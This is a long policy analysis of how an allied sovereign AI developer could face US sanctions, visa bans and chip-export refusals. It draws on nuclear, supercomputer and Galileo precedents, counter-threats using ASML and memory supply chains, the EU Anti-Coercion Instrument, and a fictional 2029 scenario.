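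The president could instead use emergency powers, as he did against the ICC. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine blocked the government from enforcing that order against two American human-rights advocates, finding that it probably violated their right to free speech. An AI researcher might bring a similar case, but judges would probably accept limits on training a powerful model more readily than limits on giving legal advice to a court.

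Existing criminal law may be enough to deter recruits. Leicht describes hiring from the labs as "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage". Under the Economic Espionage Act, stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government or a body it controls carries up to 15 years in prison. A company owned by allied treasuries might well count as such a body. Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, under the Act for allegedly taking files about AI chips to benefit China. Researchers are allowed to use their general skills in a new job, but in AI research those skills are hard to separate from trade secrets, and a single arrest could halt recruitment for months.

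### Visa bans

A visa ban has much smaller drawbacks for Washington than sanctions do. On 23 December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, though they kept their bank accounts and email. It accused them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. They were Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner behind the Digital Services Act, and four leaders of groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

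A US entry ban on the project's founders would be a nuisance, since they would have to recruit American researchers by video or in Vancouver. A ban on its employees would be worse, because many foreign researchers in California have a home and a partner's job there, and may see the project as a four-year job before going back. Washington could stop them from returning, and American courts rarely review visa refusals made abroad. This threat would work best on foreigners, who are least affected by a rule that restricts US persons.

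### Why a listing may stay unlikely

The United States has never sanctioned an allied government's AI laboratory. The closest case is probably the Turkish government's defence procurement agency. In December 2020 Washington barred American export licences for the agency and froze its head's assets because Turkey, a NATO member, had bought Russian air-defence missiles. It did not freeze the agency's own property. An AI company run from Paris and Ottawa would not give Washington a comparable excuse for sanctions.

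The court also differs from a sovereign AI project as a target. It can issue arrest warrants for Americans, and Rubio says both parties object to it (Lee, 2026, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*). It buys little from American companies, whereas sanctioning one of Nvidia's large customers could drive other foreign buyers away. Washington could also get most of the effect of sanctioning an AI project by delaying its chip licences, with far less publicity.

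Still, the court's case weakens the argument that allied support for a target would restrain the United States. Canada, Denmark, Germany, France, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain jointly objected to the October sanctions, and Rubio said he expected America's allies to join the sanctions instead. These countries make up most of the likely coalition. They fund the court, and the Netherlands hosts it, but their support did not protect it.

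The threat of sanctions might also be enough. In December 2019 Congress approved sanctions on ships laying Nord Stream 2, a Russian-owned gas pipeline that the German government supported. Allseas, the Swiss-based contractor, stopped work within a day of the president's signature, and construction did not resume for about a year. Washington later waived sanctions on the pipeline's operating company to repair relations with Berlin, but only after the project had been delayed. The builders of the AI project's first data centres would also have to choose between the project and their American business, and most of them have more business in America than Allseas did.

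## Earlier allied projects that met American refusal: Britain's bomb, France's supercomputers and Galileo

No ally has yet built a frontier AI developer against American wishes, but several have built other strategic technologies after Washington refused to help or tried to dissuade them. Britain made its own nuclear weapons after 1946, France made a hydrogen bomb without the American computers it wanted, and the EU built a rival to America's satellite navigation system. All three projects succeeded, and Britain, France and the EU each later came to terms with Washington. How encouraging this is for a coalition depends on how much the refusals hurt these projects and how many other allies gave up.

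### Britain after the McMahon Act

In September 1941 Britain became the first country to decide to build an atomic bomb. British officials thought they were ahead of the United States and passed up President Roosevelt's early proposal for a joint project, according to Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, had argued against asking the Americans to do the work, writing that however much he trusted his neighbour, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy".

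A year later America's Manhattan Project had taken the lead, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. The Americans were now the reluctant partner, and the two countries did not pool their efforts until August 1943.

The partnership ended soon after the war. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, which made passing on restricted nuclear information, civilian or military, a crime punishable by death. The US considered that the Act replaced its wartime agreements with Britain, including a 1944 promise of full collaboration after the war that Roosevelt had never told anyone in his government about.

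Britain had begun planning to produce plutonium in September 1945, but ministers did not approve a weapons programme until January 1947, five months after the Act. "We could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly," said Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary. Ministers made the decision in a secret meeting from which they excluded the main economic ministers. A coalition could not decide in secret like this, because it would have to ask two dozen parliaments for $500 billion.

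British scientists kept the knowledge they had gained before the Act. About twenty of them had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, and one, William Penney, later led the British design work. Leicht's plan to hire researchers from American AI labs similarly relies on what they already know.

Britain also had uranium that Washington needed. It was receiving half the Belgian Congo's shipments while the American programme ran critically short. In early 1948 it gave up part of that supply, and its right to be asked before the United States used the bomb, in return for technical information. The Pentagon doubted that Britain was a safe place for atomic plants, and the information soon became controversial. In February 1950 the exposure of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme, as a Soviet spy ended any real chance of a joint effort. By then the United States had the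 uranium, which Britain had given up for cooperation that Washington could stop at any time.

Britain tested its first bomb on 3 October 1952, 69 months after the decision to build it. Nobody can say exactly how long the McMahon Act delayed it. The Soviet Union, which had stolen American designs and spent far more, needed about 48 months from August 1945. If American help had allowed Britain to work at that speed, the refusal delayed the bomb by about 21 months. But Britain was also nearly bankrupt and short of materials, so even full cooperation might not have saved that much time.

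A month after the British test, the United States exploded its first thermonuclear device. In July 1954, Churchill's government decided to build a hydrogen bomb too. *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) dates Britain's success to 15 May 1957, but Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear* gives 8 November, when a 1.8-megaton bomb exploded over Christmas Island. The May test had yielded much less than its designers wanted. On either date, Britain succeeded less than three and a half years after the decision, without American help.

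In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, which made Americans feel vulnerable. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, proposed pooling efforts against the Russians, and President Eisenhower agreed. In 1958 Congress amended the Act to allow exchanges of weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, a condition only Britain then met. The two governments signed a defence agreement that July, almost 12 years after the Act. Britain would not have qualified without a bomb, but having one for more than five years had not been enough to restore cooperation.

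The settlement made Britain newly dependent on American weapons technology. Britain adapted an American warhead and planned to carry its weapons on Skybolt, an American missile. Washington cancelled Skybolt in 1962 and sold Britain Polaris missiles instead. A coalition that built its own model and then accepted American help with the next one could become dependent in the same way.

### France and the Control Data computers

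France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960. According to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, American officials feared that a French force could start an arms race in Western Europe or even a nuclear war, and they were already at odds with Paris over how to organise the Western alliance. In April 1964 the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* ordered agencies to prevent any help likely to significantly affect the "timing, quality or costs" of the French effort.

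Late that year the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had to apply the order to two French requests, one for 63 kilograms of uranium-235 under a 1959 agreement and one for two computers. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant*, Rusk urged quick approval of the uranium because Paris would see a refusal as breaking a firm commitment. No such agreement covered the computers, so his decision on them depended largely on whether blocking them would slow the French programme enough to justify interfering with trade. An agreement between governments would similarly help an AI coalition, since breaking it would harm Washington more than blocking an ordinary sale.

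The French Atomic Energy Commission had taken an interest in the newest large computers from IBM and Control Data. Washington refused the export licence in May 1965, according to Mounier-Kuhn's *Les supercalculateurs* (2013). Control Data's 6600, then the world's fastest computer, was about three times as fast as the IBM Stretch, according to michalbrennek's online history *CDC 6600*. The French weapons designers already had a Stretch, so the ban slowed their calculations but did not prevent them.

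The full ban lasted 17 months. In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the US Treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, agreed that the Commission's civil side could buy large American computers but its weapons division could not. The civil side received a 6600 a year later and a large IBM machine in 1968. Since both divisions belonged to one agency, American officials presumably found it hard to check who used the computers.

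Fowler cited the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, arguing that exporting a computer might count as helping France carry out such tests. Two American officials later saw "little basis" for this reading. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models also relied on a stretched interpretation of the law. In both cases, the supplier obeyed long before anyone settled the legal question.

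### What Plan Calcul achieved

In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle's government launched Plan Calcul, France's first national programme for information technology. People often describe it as the French answer to the computer ban, but the government also wanted a French manufacturer after the American company General Electric took over Bull, France's leading computer maker, in 1964.

Plan Calcul's goal, by Mounier-Kuhn's account, was for a new company, CII, to make mid-range computers for business. The plan was not meant to replace the supercomputer the US had withheld. Plans for a large computer, the P4, stayed very vague, and a machine a step below it was meant to match a middling IBM model. By the time CII existed, the civil side of the Commission could buy American supercomputers again.

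Kuo (2022), in *Plan Calcul*, found that the French government hoped to create an ordinary industrial business but ended up as its funder, entrepreneur and customer. In 1973 CII joined Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in a European venture called Unidata. France pulled out two years later and merged CII with a company partly owned by Honeywell, an American manufacturer. A sovereign AI developer that sold mainly to its owners could also fail to become an independent business, especially once American models were freely on sale again.

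### What the computer ban cost the French bomb

France exploded its first hydrogen bomb on 24 August 1968, eight and a half years after its first atomic test. China had taken less than three years. Billaud and Journé blame the French authorities for the delay rather than the American computer ban. The defence ministry refused for years to pay for thermonuclear research because it wanted simpler warheads quickly, and de Gaulle made the hydrogen bomb urgent only in January 1966, when he feared that China would get one first.

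Their account suggests that the designers mainly lacked an idea. In June 1965, a month after Washington refused the licence, the head of the fusion branch at the Limeil weapons laboratory asked for all the laboratory's computing power to write a new simulation program. Pierre Billaud, who ran Limeil, thought the problem was conceptual and removed him. In April 1967 a colleague, Michel Carayol, worked out that X-rays from a small fission explosion could compress the fusion fuel, but his superiors paid little attention. That September a British weapons scientist told the French to look for something simpler, which confirmed that Carayol was right. Billaud estimates that the tip saved them one or two months.

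Billaud is hardly a neutral witness, since he lost his post in March 1966 over the slow progress. But he could have blamed a shortage of computers, and instead he writes that France had powerful American machines. The ban probably delayed the 1968 test by months at most, though it may have made later warheads slower or more expensive to design.

An AI developer short of computing power would suffer more than the physicists at Limeil did, because it needs large experiments to find new ideas.

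### How the ban outlived the quarrel

In February 1970 President Richard Nixon secretly agreed to help France with its ballistic missiles. He and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, thought better French forces would strengthen the West against the Soviet Union. But the ban on computers for weapons work stayed in place, and in 1974 American officials advised IBM not to pursue a French request for such a computer.

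The next year Control Data applied to sell the French weapons division its newer 7600. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt describe the confusion that followed in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*. Kissinger, by now also secretary of state, had told the French he would consider the request sympathetically, and they had ordered the machine. Officials in the departments handling the licence hesitated because their only written guidance was the 1964 order and the 1966 deal. IBM protested that it had obeyed the ban while a competitor was about to get an exception. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt proposed approving one computer from whichever company France chose, but Kissinger turned them down.

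In May 1976 Kissinger changed course, arguing in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* that refusing the 7600 would not prevent France from developing its nuclear forces, "though it may slow that process somewhat". He recommended an exception, to be announced after satisfactory talks with the French president, and hoped it would encourage France to tighten its rules on nuclear exports. Ford left no written decision on the memo. Despite goodwill at the top, no computer had been released in more than a year, because nobody had withdrawn the old instructions. A coalition that settled a dispute with Washington over AI should ask for the formal repeal of any restrictions as well as friendly assurances.

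Kissinger also saw the missile help as a way to divide Europeans. He hoped that offering it in small pieces would sharpen the rivalry between France and Britain and "keep Europe from developing their unity as a bloc against us". A generous American offer to one member of an AI coalition could have the same purpose.

### Galileo

The EU planned Galileo as an alternative to GPS, the satellite navigation system run by the American military. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made the GPS signal less accurate for civilians, and Europeans worried that it might degrade or block the signal in a crisis. Their worry was much like today's fear of an AI "kill switch".

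European companies could build Galileo's satellites, atomic clocks and rockets, so Washington had little to withhold and tried persuasion instead. In December 2001, as EU transport ministers prepared to decide on funding, the US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers about the risks to NATO. The transport ministers postponed the decision, though several also had doubts about the cost. In March 2002 the State Department said it saw no compelling need for the system. The EU approved the money later that month. American lobbying had helped delay the decision by about three months.

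The more serious dispute was about frequencies. The Pentagon was adding a new encrypted signal to GPS for its own forces, and the EU wanted to broadcast Galileo's secure government signal in the same part of the spectrum. In a war the United States might want to jam Galileo so that an enemy couldn't use it, but if the signals overlapped, it would also jam its own forces' GPS signal. The problem looked worse after October 2003, when China agreed to invest in Galileo.

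In June 2004 the EU and the United States signed an agreement on Galileo and GPS. The EU changed its signals so that either side could jam the other's without losing its own, and both adopted a common civilian signal so that ordinary receivers could use the two systems together. The EU gave up some protection against American jamming but kept control of its system.

Galileo was supposed to start in 2008 but offered its first services only in December 2016. Most of the delay was Europe's fault. Governments argued about contracts, and the consortium of companies that was meant to share the cost collapsed in 2007, leaving the EU to pay. Galileo also did not stay fully independent of the United States. The EU used the American company SpaceX to launch four Galileo satellites in 2024, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had ended launches on Russian rockets and Europe's new Ariane 6 was running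 late.

The signals agreement is perhaps the most useful precedent for an AI coalition. Washington had a specific military objection, and engineers could meet it without abandoning the project. A coalition could likewise address security objections, though not commercial ones, by offering to test its models for dangerous hacking abilities before release and to protect their parameters to an agreed standard.

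### Programmes that Washington stopped

The British, French and Galileo projects are well known partly because they succeeded. In 1965 the president's Committee on Nuclear Proliferation urged Washington to "affect directly the motivations of individual nations" considering nuclear weapons, and in some cases this worked.

South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of troops. It arranged to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium from reactor fuel. In 1975 American officials warned that the purchase could damage the alliance and hold up financing for a civilian power reactor. They also pressured the foreign suppliers. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976.

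Taiwan took longer to stop its nuclear weapons programme. It bought a research reactor from Canada and was working on separating plutonium when American pressure led it to promise in 1976 not to reprocess spent fuel. Some work continued in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official in the programme who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States. Washington then insisted that Taiwan shut the reactor, and it did.

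The closest parallel to a costly AI project may be the Lavi, a fighter aircraft that Israel began developing around 1980. It had an American engine and relied heavily on American military aid. The Reagan administration came to oppose it as too expensive and offered American F-16s instead. In August 1987, after prototypes had flown, the Israeli cabinet cancelled the Lavi by 12 votes to 11.

South Korea, Taiwan and Israel all relied on the United States for their security far more directly than France did. Their projects also reached a point where they could not continue without something from abroad. An AI project would have the same dependence during its first two years. South Korea is also one of the members Leicht would most like to recruit.

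Pressure on suppliers does not always work quickly or completely. In March 1976 Kissinger asked France not to sell a similar plant to Pakistan. The French foreign minister called the American campaign against his country's nuclear exports "tendentious" and saw no reason not to sign, according to the U.S. Department of State's *France, 1973–1976*. France backed out two years later, but Pakistan had meanwhile turned to enriching uranium, and it eventually built a bomb.

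These cases can't show how often American pressure succeeds. Governments that drop an idea after a private warning leave few records, and nobody counts the projects that officials never proposed because they expected trouble. The pressure probably succeeds more often than the famous cases suggest.

### How far the comparison holds

Delay matters more for a frontier AI developer than it did for these projects, and this is the greatest difference between them. Britain's first atomic bomb was behind the best American weapons within a month, but it could still destroy a city, which was enough to deter an enemy. A late AI model would still be useful, but it would not meet the reference project's aim of keeping up with the frontier.

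Suppose that a project plans a training run as large as the biggest in the world, then starts it t years late without making it any larger. If the biggest runs grow fourfold a year, as assumed earlier, the late run would have this share of the computing used at the frontier:

share = 1 / 4^t

The table applies the formula to delays as long as those in the three histories.

| Delay | Historical example | Share of a frontier run |
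|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Galileo's postponed funding decision | 71% |
| 17 months | France's wait for a civil computer licence | 14% |
| 21 months | Rough estimate for Britain's first bomb | 9% |
| 30 months | Galileo's dispute with Washington, from start to finish | 3% |

A project could make up for lost time by using more chips, if it could still buy them, but that would be expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge AI multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, so a two-year delay would make the same place at the frontier between 4 and 12 times as expensive. Leicht's figures rise more slowly, by about a fifth in six months, perhaps because they also cover staff, buildings and political support.

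Latecomers have some advantages in both nuclear weapons and AI. Billaud and Journé point out that French physicists knew from the start that hydrogen bombs worked and what fuel they used, while the first American designers had to find this out. A late AI developer could similarly learn from published methods and open-weight models.

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, draw a different lesson from nuclear history. They want Europe to copy Japan, which has the plutonium, industry and expertise to build a bomb fairly quickly but has not done so. Their proposed "AI latency" is the ability to produce a "good enough" model in a crisis, with shared computers, skilled staff and an agreed trigger for using them. This would cost far less than the reference project. But a reserve of AI chips would be out of date in a few years, while Japan's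 plutonium will still be usable in twenty, so Europe would have to keep renewing its latent capacity. In a crisis, it would still start well behind the frontier.

The three projects also needed much less from abroad than an AI developer would. Britain had its own engineers and a share of the Congo's uranium. France wanted one or two computers and could have borrowed time on someone else's. A full Galileo constellation has about 30 satellites. The reference project needs 3 million chips, which is too many to borrow or buy discreetly.

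Even the settlements may be a poor guide for an AI coalition, because the allies had time to wait for them. Britain waited almost 12 years, and Galileo's dispute lasted two and a half, longer than the whole early phase on Leicht's schedule. Congress also resumed nuclear cooperation only with an ally that had already built its own weapons. The coalition would have nothing comparable to show until about month 24, so it would have to get through its most vulnerable period before it could expect an offer like the one Britain received in 1958.

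## Counter-threats: lithography machines, memory chips and the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

Leicht wants the coalition to threaten that, if the United States stops selling it chips, it will withhold goods that American AI companies need. The main ones are ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which have no competitor; the German mirrors and lasers inside them; Japanese chipmaking chemicals; and South Korean high-bandwidth memory.

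### How soon each stop would hurt

No government has tried this against the United States, so the times and costs below are estimates based on how chip factories work.

A halt to new EUV machines would take longest to hurt, because chipmakers need months to install one and the machines they already have would keep working. If a chipmaker runs 200 and expects 30 more each year, a one-year halt would leave it with 200 instead of 230, or 13 per cent less capacity than planned. ASML would be hurt much sooner. If it sells 50 machines a year at about €220 million each, it would lose €11 billion in sales. It couldn't sell them to China instead, since the Dutch government has never allowed that.

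Stopping maintenance would work faster, because EUV machines need regular replacement parts and ASML's engineers work inside its customers' factories. Output might start falling within weeks. But an advanced wafer spends three months or more in the factory, so AI companies would keep receiving chips for a while.

Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines, and TRUMPF makes the lasers. The Centre for Future Generations' *Submission to the European Commission’s public consultation for the Chips Act* counts both companies, along with ASML, among Europe's chokepoints. The two German companies sell their EUV parts only to ASML, so withholding the parts would just be another way of stopping ASML's machines, but Germany could do it if the Netherlands hesitated.

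Japanese companies make most of the advanced photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that chipmakers spread on wafers. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export licensing for photoresists and two other chip materials going to South Korea. South Korean chipmakers drew on stocks and found other sources, and none of their factories is known to have stopped production. Japanese makers of hydrogen fluoride, one of the three materials, lost much of their South Korean business. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

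Withholding memory chips would take effect fastest, because manufacturers attach memory to the processor near the end of production. Output of finished AI chips would stop once memory stocks ran out. But South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung would lose some of their most profitable sales, and the third maker, Micron, is American and would try to take their customers.

| Withheld item | Likely delay before American AI companies get fewer chips | Main loss to the supplier |
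|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | 1 to 2 years | About €11 billion in sales a year |
| EUV servicing and spare parts | 4 to 6 months | Service income and customers' trust |
| German mirrors and lasers | Over a year, or sooner for spare parts | Most sales to ASML |
| Japanese photoresists | 4 to 8 months | Customers who find other sources |
| South Korean memory | 1 to 3 months | Its most profitable customers, partly to Micron |

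American labs would also keep the chips they already had. If a lab's computing power would otherwise double every year, six months without new chips would leave it with about 71 per cent of what it had planned. That would hurt a lab competing with others, but a general shortage would affect them all at once.

### Leicht's coercion shield

Leicht calls his plan a "coercion shield". He concedes that chokepoints are normally of limited use, but says this threat might work better than the usual talk about ASML because the whole coalition would have agreed to it in advance and because it would put pressure on Nvidia as well as on the US government.

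If sales to the project were banned, Nvidia would normally lose one replaceable customer. With the shield, it could also lose part of its own supply, which would give it a stronger reason to lobby for the sales to continue. Nvidia would also like to depend less on a few very large buyers, and selling to the project would help with that.

The demand is modest, since Washington would only have to keep allowing the sales. Leicht assumes that American officials will believe they are ahead and will accept a rival they don't take seriously rather than risk their own chip supply. He still calls the plan "a highly risky bet", because it would use up leverage that the coalition could have used to seek access to American models.

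The shield is meant only as a response to a halt in chip sales. If Washington put a tariff on champagne, few people would believe that Europe would shut down chip factories in reply. Nvidia might also respond by urging Washington to punish the Dutch. And because officials could halt sales by leaving licence applications unanswered, the coalition would need to define a halt in advance, for example as deliveries more than 60 days late without a reason from the supplier.

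### How the Anti-Coercion Instrument works

The EU's main legal tool for carrying out such a threat is the Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since 27 December 2023. *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023) defines economic coercion as applying or threatening a measure that affects trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. The definition covers failures to act as well as actions, so ignoring licence applications could qualify if the EU could show that Washington was doing so for that purpose.

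The procedure has five steps:

1. The Commission examines the measure, normally for no more than four months.
2. The Council, in which national governments vote, decides whether the measure is coercion. It should act within eight weeks and normally takes no more than ten. It needs a qualified majority, which means 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.
3. The Commission asks the other country to stop and offers talks. It normally has up to six months to assess whether countermeasures are justified.
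4. The Commission drafts countermeasures, and a committee of national representatives votes on them, again by qualified majority. If the committee can't reach an opinion, the Commission may not adopt the draft.
5. The measures take effect after a delay of normally up to three months, during which the other country can still back down.

The usual time limits under the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument add up to about 15 months, though the Centre for Future Generations estimates that the delay could be nearly a year. If Washington blocked the project's chips at month 12, European countermeasures subject to a 15-month delay might not begin until month 27, after the project's early phase.

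These are upper limits, so the EU could move faster. If another country has only threatened a measure, the EU can also adopt its response in advance and apply it from the day the threat is carried out. A public American ultimatum would therefore give the coalition time to prepare, unlike a quiet delay in licensing.

As countermeasures, the EU can raise tariffs, restrict services and investment, exclude companies from public contracts, limit their access to its financial markets and suspend some protection of their intellectual property. It can also restrict exports, including exports of goods already under export control, such as EUV machines.

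Two legal conditions would make the Anti-Coercion Instrument harder to use. Countermeasures may not exceed the injury to the EU, and lawyers would struggle to show that shutting down much of the world's advanced chip production was proportionate to one delayed order. The EU must also consider whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern, such as peace and security. The US would almost certainly justify chip controls on national-security grounds, and the Centre for Future Generations doubts that the instrument would cover controls justified that way.

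The instrument is also available only to the EU. The regulation allows the Commission to coordinate with other countries facing similar pressure, but Canada, Japan and South Korea would have to act under their own laws.

### A tool the EU has never used

The EU had not used the Anti-Coercion Instrument by early October 2026, according to China.com, and whether it ever would was still under discussion in November. A year earlier, Germany was ready to discuss using it against China, and a German official said it was "time to talk" (RBC-Ukraine, 2025). According to GPPi (2026), Europe's threat to use it over Greenland shows that President Trump responds to pressure, though it was not the only pressure on him.

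Governments hesitate partly because coercion usually hurts only some of them. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a paper from the Global Trade Policy Observatory, examined 27 publicly documented cases against EU members since 2016. The broadest case directly affected seven countries, fewer than half of the 15 needed for a majority, and 12 members did not appear in the data. The Council vote does not itself harm the other country, but governments already worry about possible retaliation at that stage.

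An AI dispute could be somewhat different, because if all 27 governments had paid into the project, a US block on its chips would threaten money from every one of them. Still, a country that had paid €500 million and sold €20 billion of goods a year to America would have an obvious reason to let the matter drop.

GTPO proposes that the Commission alone decide whether coercion has occurred, while governments control the response. It also recommends more support for the countries that suffer most. The Commission has promised a solidarity mechanism for members facing coercion, due in December 2026.

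EU leaders also asked in October for new trade tools. One would put extra tariffs on some goods if China supplied more than 40 per cent of the EU's imports of them. Unlike the Anti-Coercion Instrument, it would take effect unless a qualified majority objected, according to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur that ifeng relayed. That voting rule would help a coalition a great deal, because undecided governments would no longer block action by abstaining. But this tool targets dependence on imports and would not let the EU withhold an EUV machine.

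Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, argue that the EU already has what it needs against coercion and lacks only the will to use it. That is mostly right, but the procedure also takes 15 months and two votes, which gives governments a lot of time to back out. Wolf (2026), in *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance*, adds that the EU has no clear guidelines for applying countermeasures, so neither its members nor Washington can easily predict what it would do.

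### When the threat would deter Washington

A simple condition shows what the threat must achieve. Washington retaliates against the project if:

B > K + qL

Here B is what the US expects to gain from retaliating; K is the losses it would bear anyway, such as lost sales; L is its loss if the coalition carries out the threat; and q is how likely the US thinks the coalition is to do so. The coalition will carry out the threat only if it would lose more by yielding.

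The following figures are illustrative. Suppose stopping the project is worth $60 billion to Washington, retaliation would cost it $15 billion in any case, and losing the coalition's supplies would cost $150 billion. The threat deters if q is at least:

(60 − 15) / 150 = 30 per cent

The coalition's threat can deter Washington even if Washington doubts that the coalition would act, but small doubts about each member quickly lower the odds that all will act. Suppose the threat requires action by the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and Washington gives each an 80 per cent chance of acting. Then q is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, which is enough to deter retaliation. If each government's chance falls to 70 per cent, q drops to 24 per cent. Washington then retaliates, because its expected cost of $15 billion plus $36 billion is less than the $60 billion it would gain.

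A smaller threat can therefore deter better than a larger one. Suppose the Netherlands and Germany could do $100 billion of damage without Japan and South Korea. If each were 70 per cent likely to follow through, q would be 49 per cent and Washington's expected cost would be $64 billion, just enough to deter it. Including Japan and South Korea would increase the possible damage, but also the chance that at least one government would back out.

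This calculation treats the four decisions as independent. If all four governments were certain to make the same decision, q would be 70 per cent. Members therefore have good reason to make one joint decision in advance instead of four separate ones during a crisis.

Washington can also lower q by threatening a second round of retaliation. Suppose yielding would cost the coalition $100 billion, while withholding supplies would cost its own companies $30 billion and bring $50 billion of further American retaliation. The coalition should then carry out its threat, because the total of $80 billion is less than the cost of yielding. If Washington could raise the further retaliation to $90 billion, the total would be $120 billion and the coalition should give in. American officials who knew this would not take the threat seriously. They could increase the expected harm without spending anything,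 for example by hinting to Warsaw that missile warnings might become less reliable.

The coalition would also lose less by yielding early, when the project had spent little and trained no models. Its threat would therefore be least convincing in the project's first months, when it most needed the chips.

China's experience in 2025 shows the value of a credible threat. Trump imposed very high tariffs on China and, as GPPi points out, backed down when Beijing retaliated. China's main weapon was its near-monopoly on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. One government controlled the export licences, manufacturers felt the shortage within weeks, and nobody doubted that Beijing would continue. ECFR's *Beijing hold’em* calls for European deterrence against China to be "capable, clear and credible". Europe has the capability in chipmaking equipment, but it has not said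 what would trigger a response and has never carried out a threat of this kind.

### American parts and Taiwanese factories

ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, and American export law reaches its products through the foreign direct product rule. If the Dutch government withheld machines from American customers, Washington could cut off the parts ASML needs to build any of its machines.

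That would hurt ASML badly, but it would not get the machines delivered, because export controls can't force a Dutch company to sell. Washington has more power over servicing, because ASML has staff and parts in the United States. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies there prioritise orders needed for national defence. He could try to use that power to keep the machines in Arizona running, at least until the spare parts ran out.

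Taiwan is a more serious problem for the coalition. Withholding machines or maintenance from TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, would damage Taiwan's most important company over a dispute that Taiwan didn't start. It would also reduce the supply of the chips that the project wants to buy. The coalition could apply the restrictions only to factories in the United States, but AI companies could then keep buying from Taiwan and would be affected much less.

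Memory chips would allow a more precise threat. South Korea could license exports of memory for Nvidia's processors on condition that a certain share of the finished processors went to the project. That would fit Leicht's aim of continued sales better than a general halt to exports, but it depends on South Korea, one of the countries least likely to join.

Brookings advises middle powers not to treat their supply-chain positions as weapons. One argument for this is that customers who feel threatened start looking for alternatives, as South Korean companies did in 2019. The United States has already started looking, and in December 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to invest up to $150 million in xLight, an American start-up developing a new light source for chipmaking. Replacing ASML entirely would probably take ten years or more, so a threat could still work during the project's first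 two years, but it would harm ASML's business long after the dispute ended.

The advice makes most sense for threats nobody intends to carry out, since these alarm customers without protecting anything. A coalition that would carry out its threat has a harder choice, because without the threat it has little to stop Washington from blocking its chips.

The Centre for Future Generations looks for measures short of withholding EUV machines, which it considers a last resort. The EU could limit American companies' access to joint research, restrict licences for European inventions, control exports of chemicals and small components, or suspend maintenance. Shutting companies out of research at imec, the Belgian chip laboratory, would be easy and credible as a threat, but it would do little immediate harm. Pausing maintenance at one factory would do more harm, and the EU could end the pause within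 days if Washington relented.

The Centre also proposes a fund to compensate companies for the sales they lose. Covering all of ASML's €11 billion would take roughly 2.5 per cent of the reference project's budget. The Dutch government would find it easier to act if the other members had already agreed to share the cost. The fund could not cover the losses from everything Washington might do next, but it would remove one reason to doubt that the Dutch would carry out their threat.

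Each EU government issues its own export licences, so Washington has been able to press The Hague alone over ASML's sales to China, which made up about 30 per cent of the company's revenue in 2023. The Centre wants EU governments to make these decisions jointly. In a workshop it cites, experts from ten European chip companies and research organisations rated the present system 2.78 out of 10 and a unified one 6.44. A joint decision would protect the Dutch from being singled out, but it would also let reluctant governments block a threat that the Netherlands was willing to make.

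### A fictional vote in 2029

*Europe 2031*, a scenario by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, describes what might happen if the EU tried to use the Anti-Coercion Instrument over AI. Its events after the summer of 2026 are fictional. In April 2029 the United States limits how much usage of the best US models American companies may sell to most of the world, and Europe's share roughly halves. The Commission opens an examination and concludes four months later that the limit is coercion.

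It then finds that most countermeasures would hurt Europe. Tariffs on American cloud services would raise the price of AI, which European companies are already short of. Excluding American suppliers from public contracts would change little, because an earlier law requires it. The Commission proposes to suspend American labs' intellectual-property rights and to block some takeovers of European companies. Restricting ASML's sales and servicing to factories in Arizona would hurt the United States most, but officials fear the American response.

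The vote fails. The Netherlands and Ireland oppose the measures because they want to protect relations with Washington, Poland and the Baltic states oppose them because they fear Russia, and Italy abstains. These seven countries have only about 28 per cent of the EU's population, and a blocking minority needs more than 35 per cent, so the proposal would pass if the other 20 countries voted for it. For the vote to fail, at least one more large country, such as Spain, or several smaller ones must also oppose the measures or abstain.

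A real vote might therefore be easier to win than the scenario suggests. But Italy's abstention counts in practice as a vote against, and Washington could concentrate on the few large countries whose votes mattered most. The scenario's account of their motives is believable because members differ today in how much they depend on American protection.

The story contains two other warnings about the coercion shield. In 2028 Washington threatens ASML over its sales to China, and the Dutch ask Japan and South Korea for a joint response. Both countries refuse after visits from senior American officials. By 2031, with help from Taiwanese partners, the United States has acquired enough EUV machines and maintenance skills to manage without ASML for longer than Europe can manage without American AI. It then demands a controlling vote over ASML.

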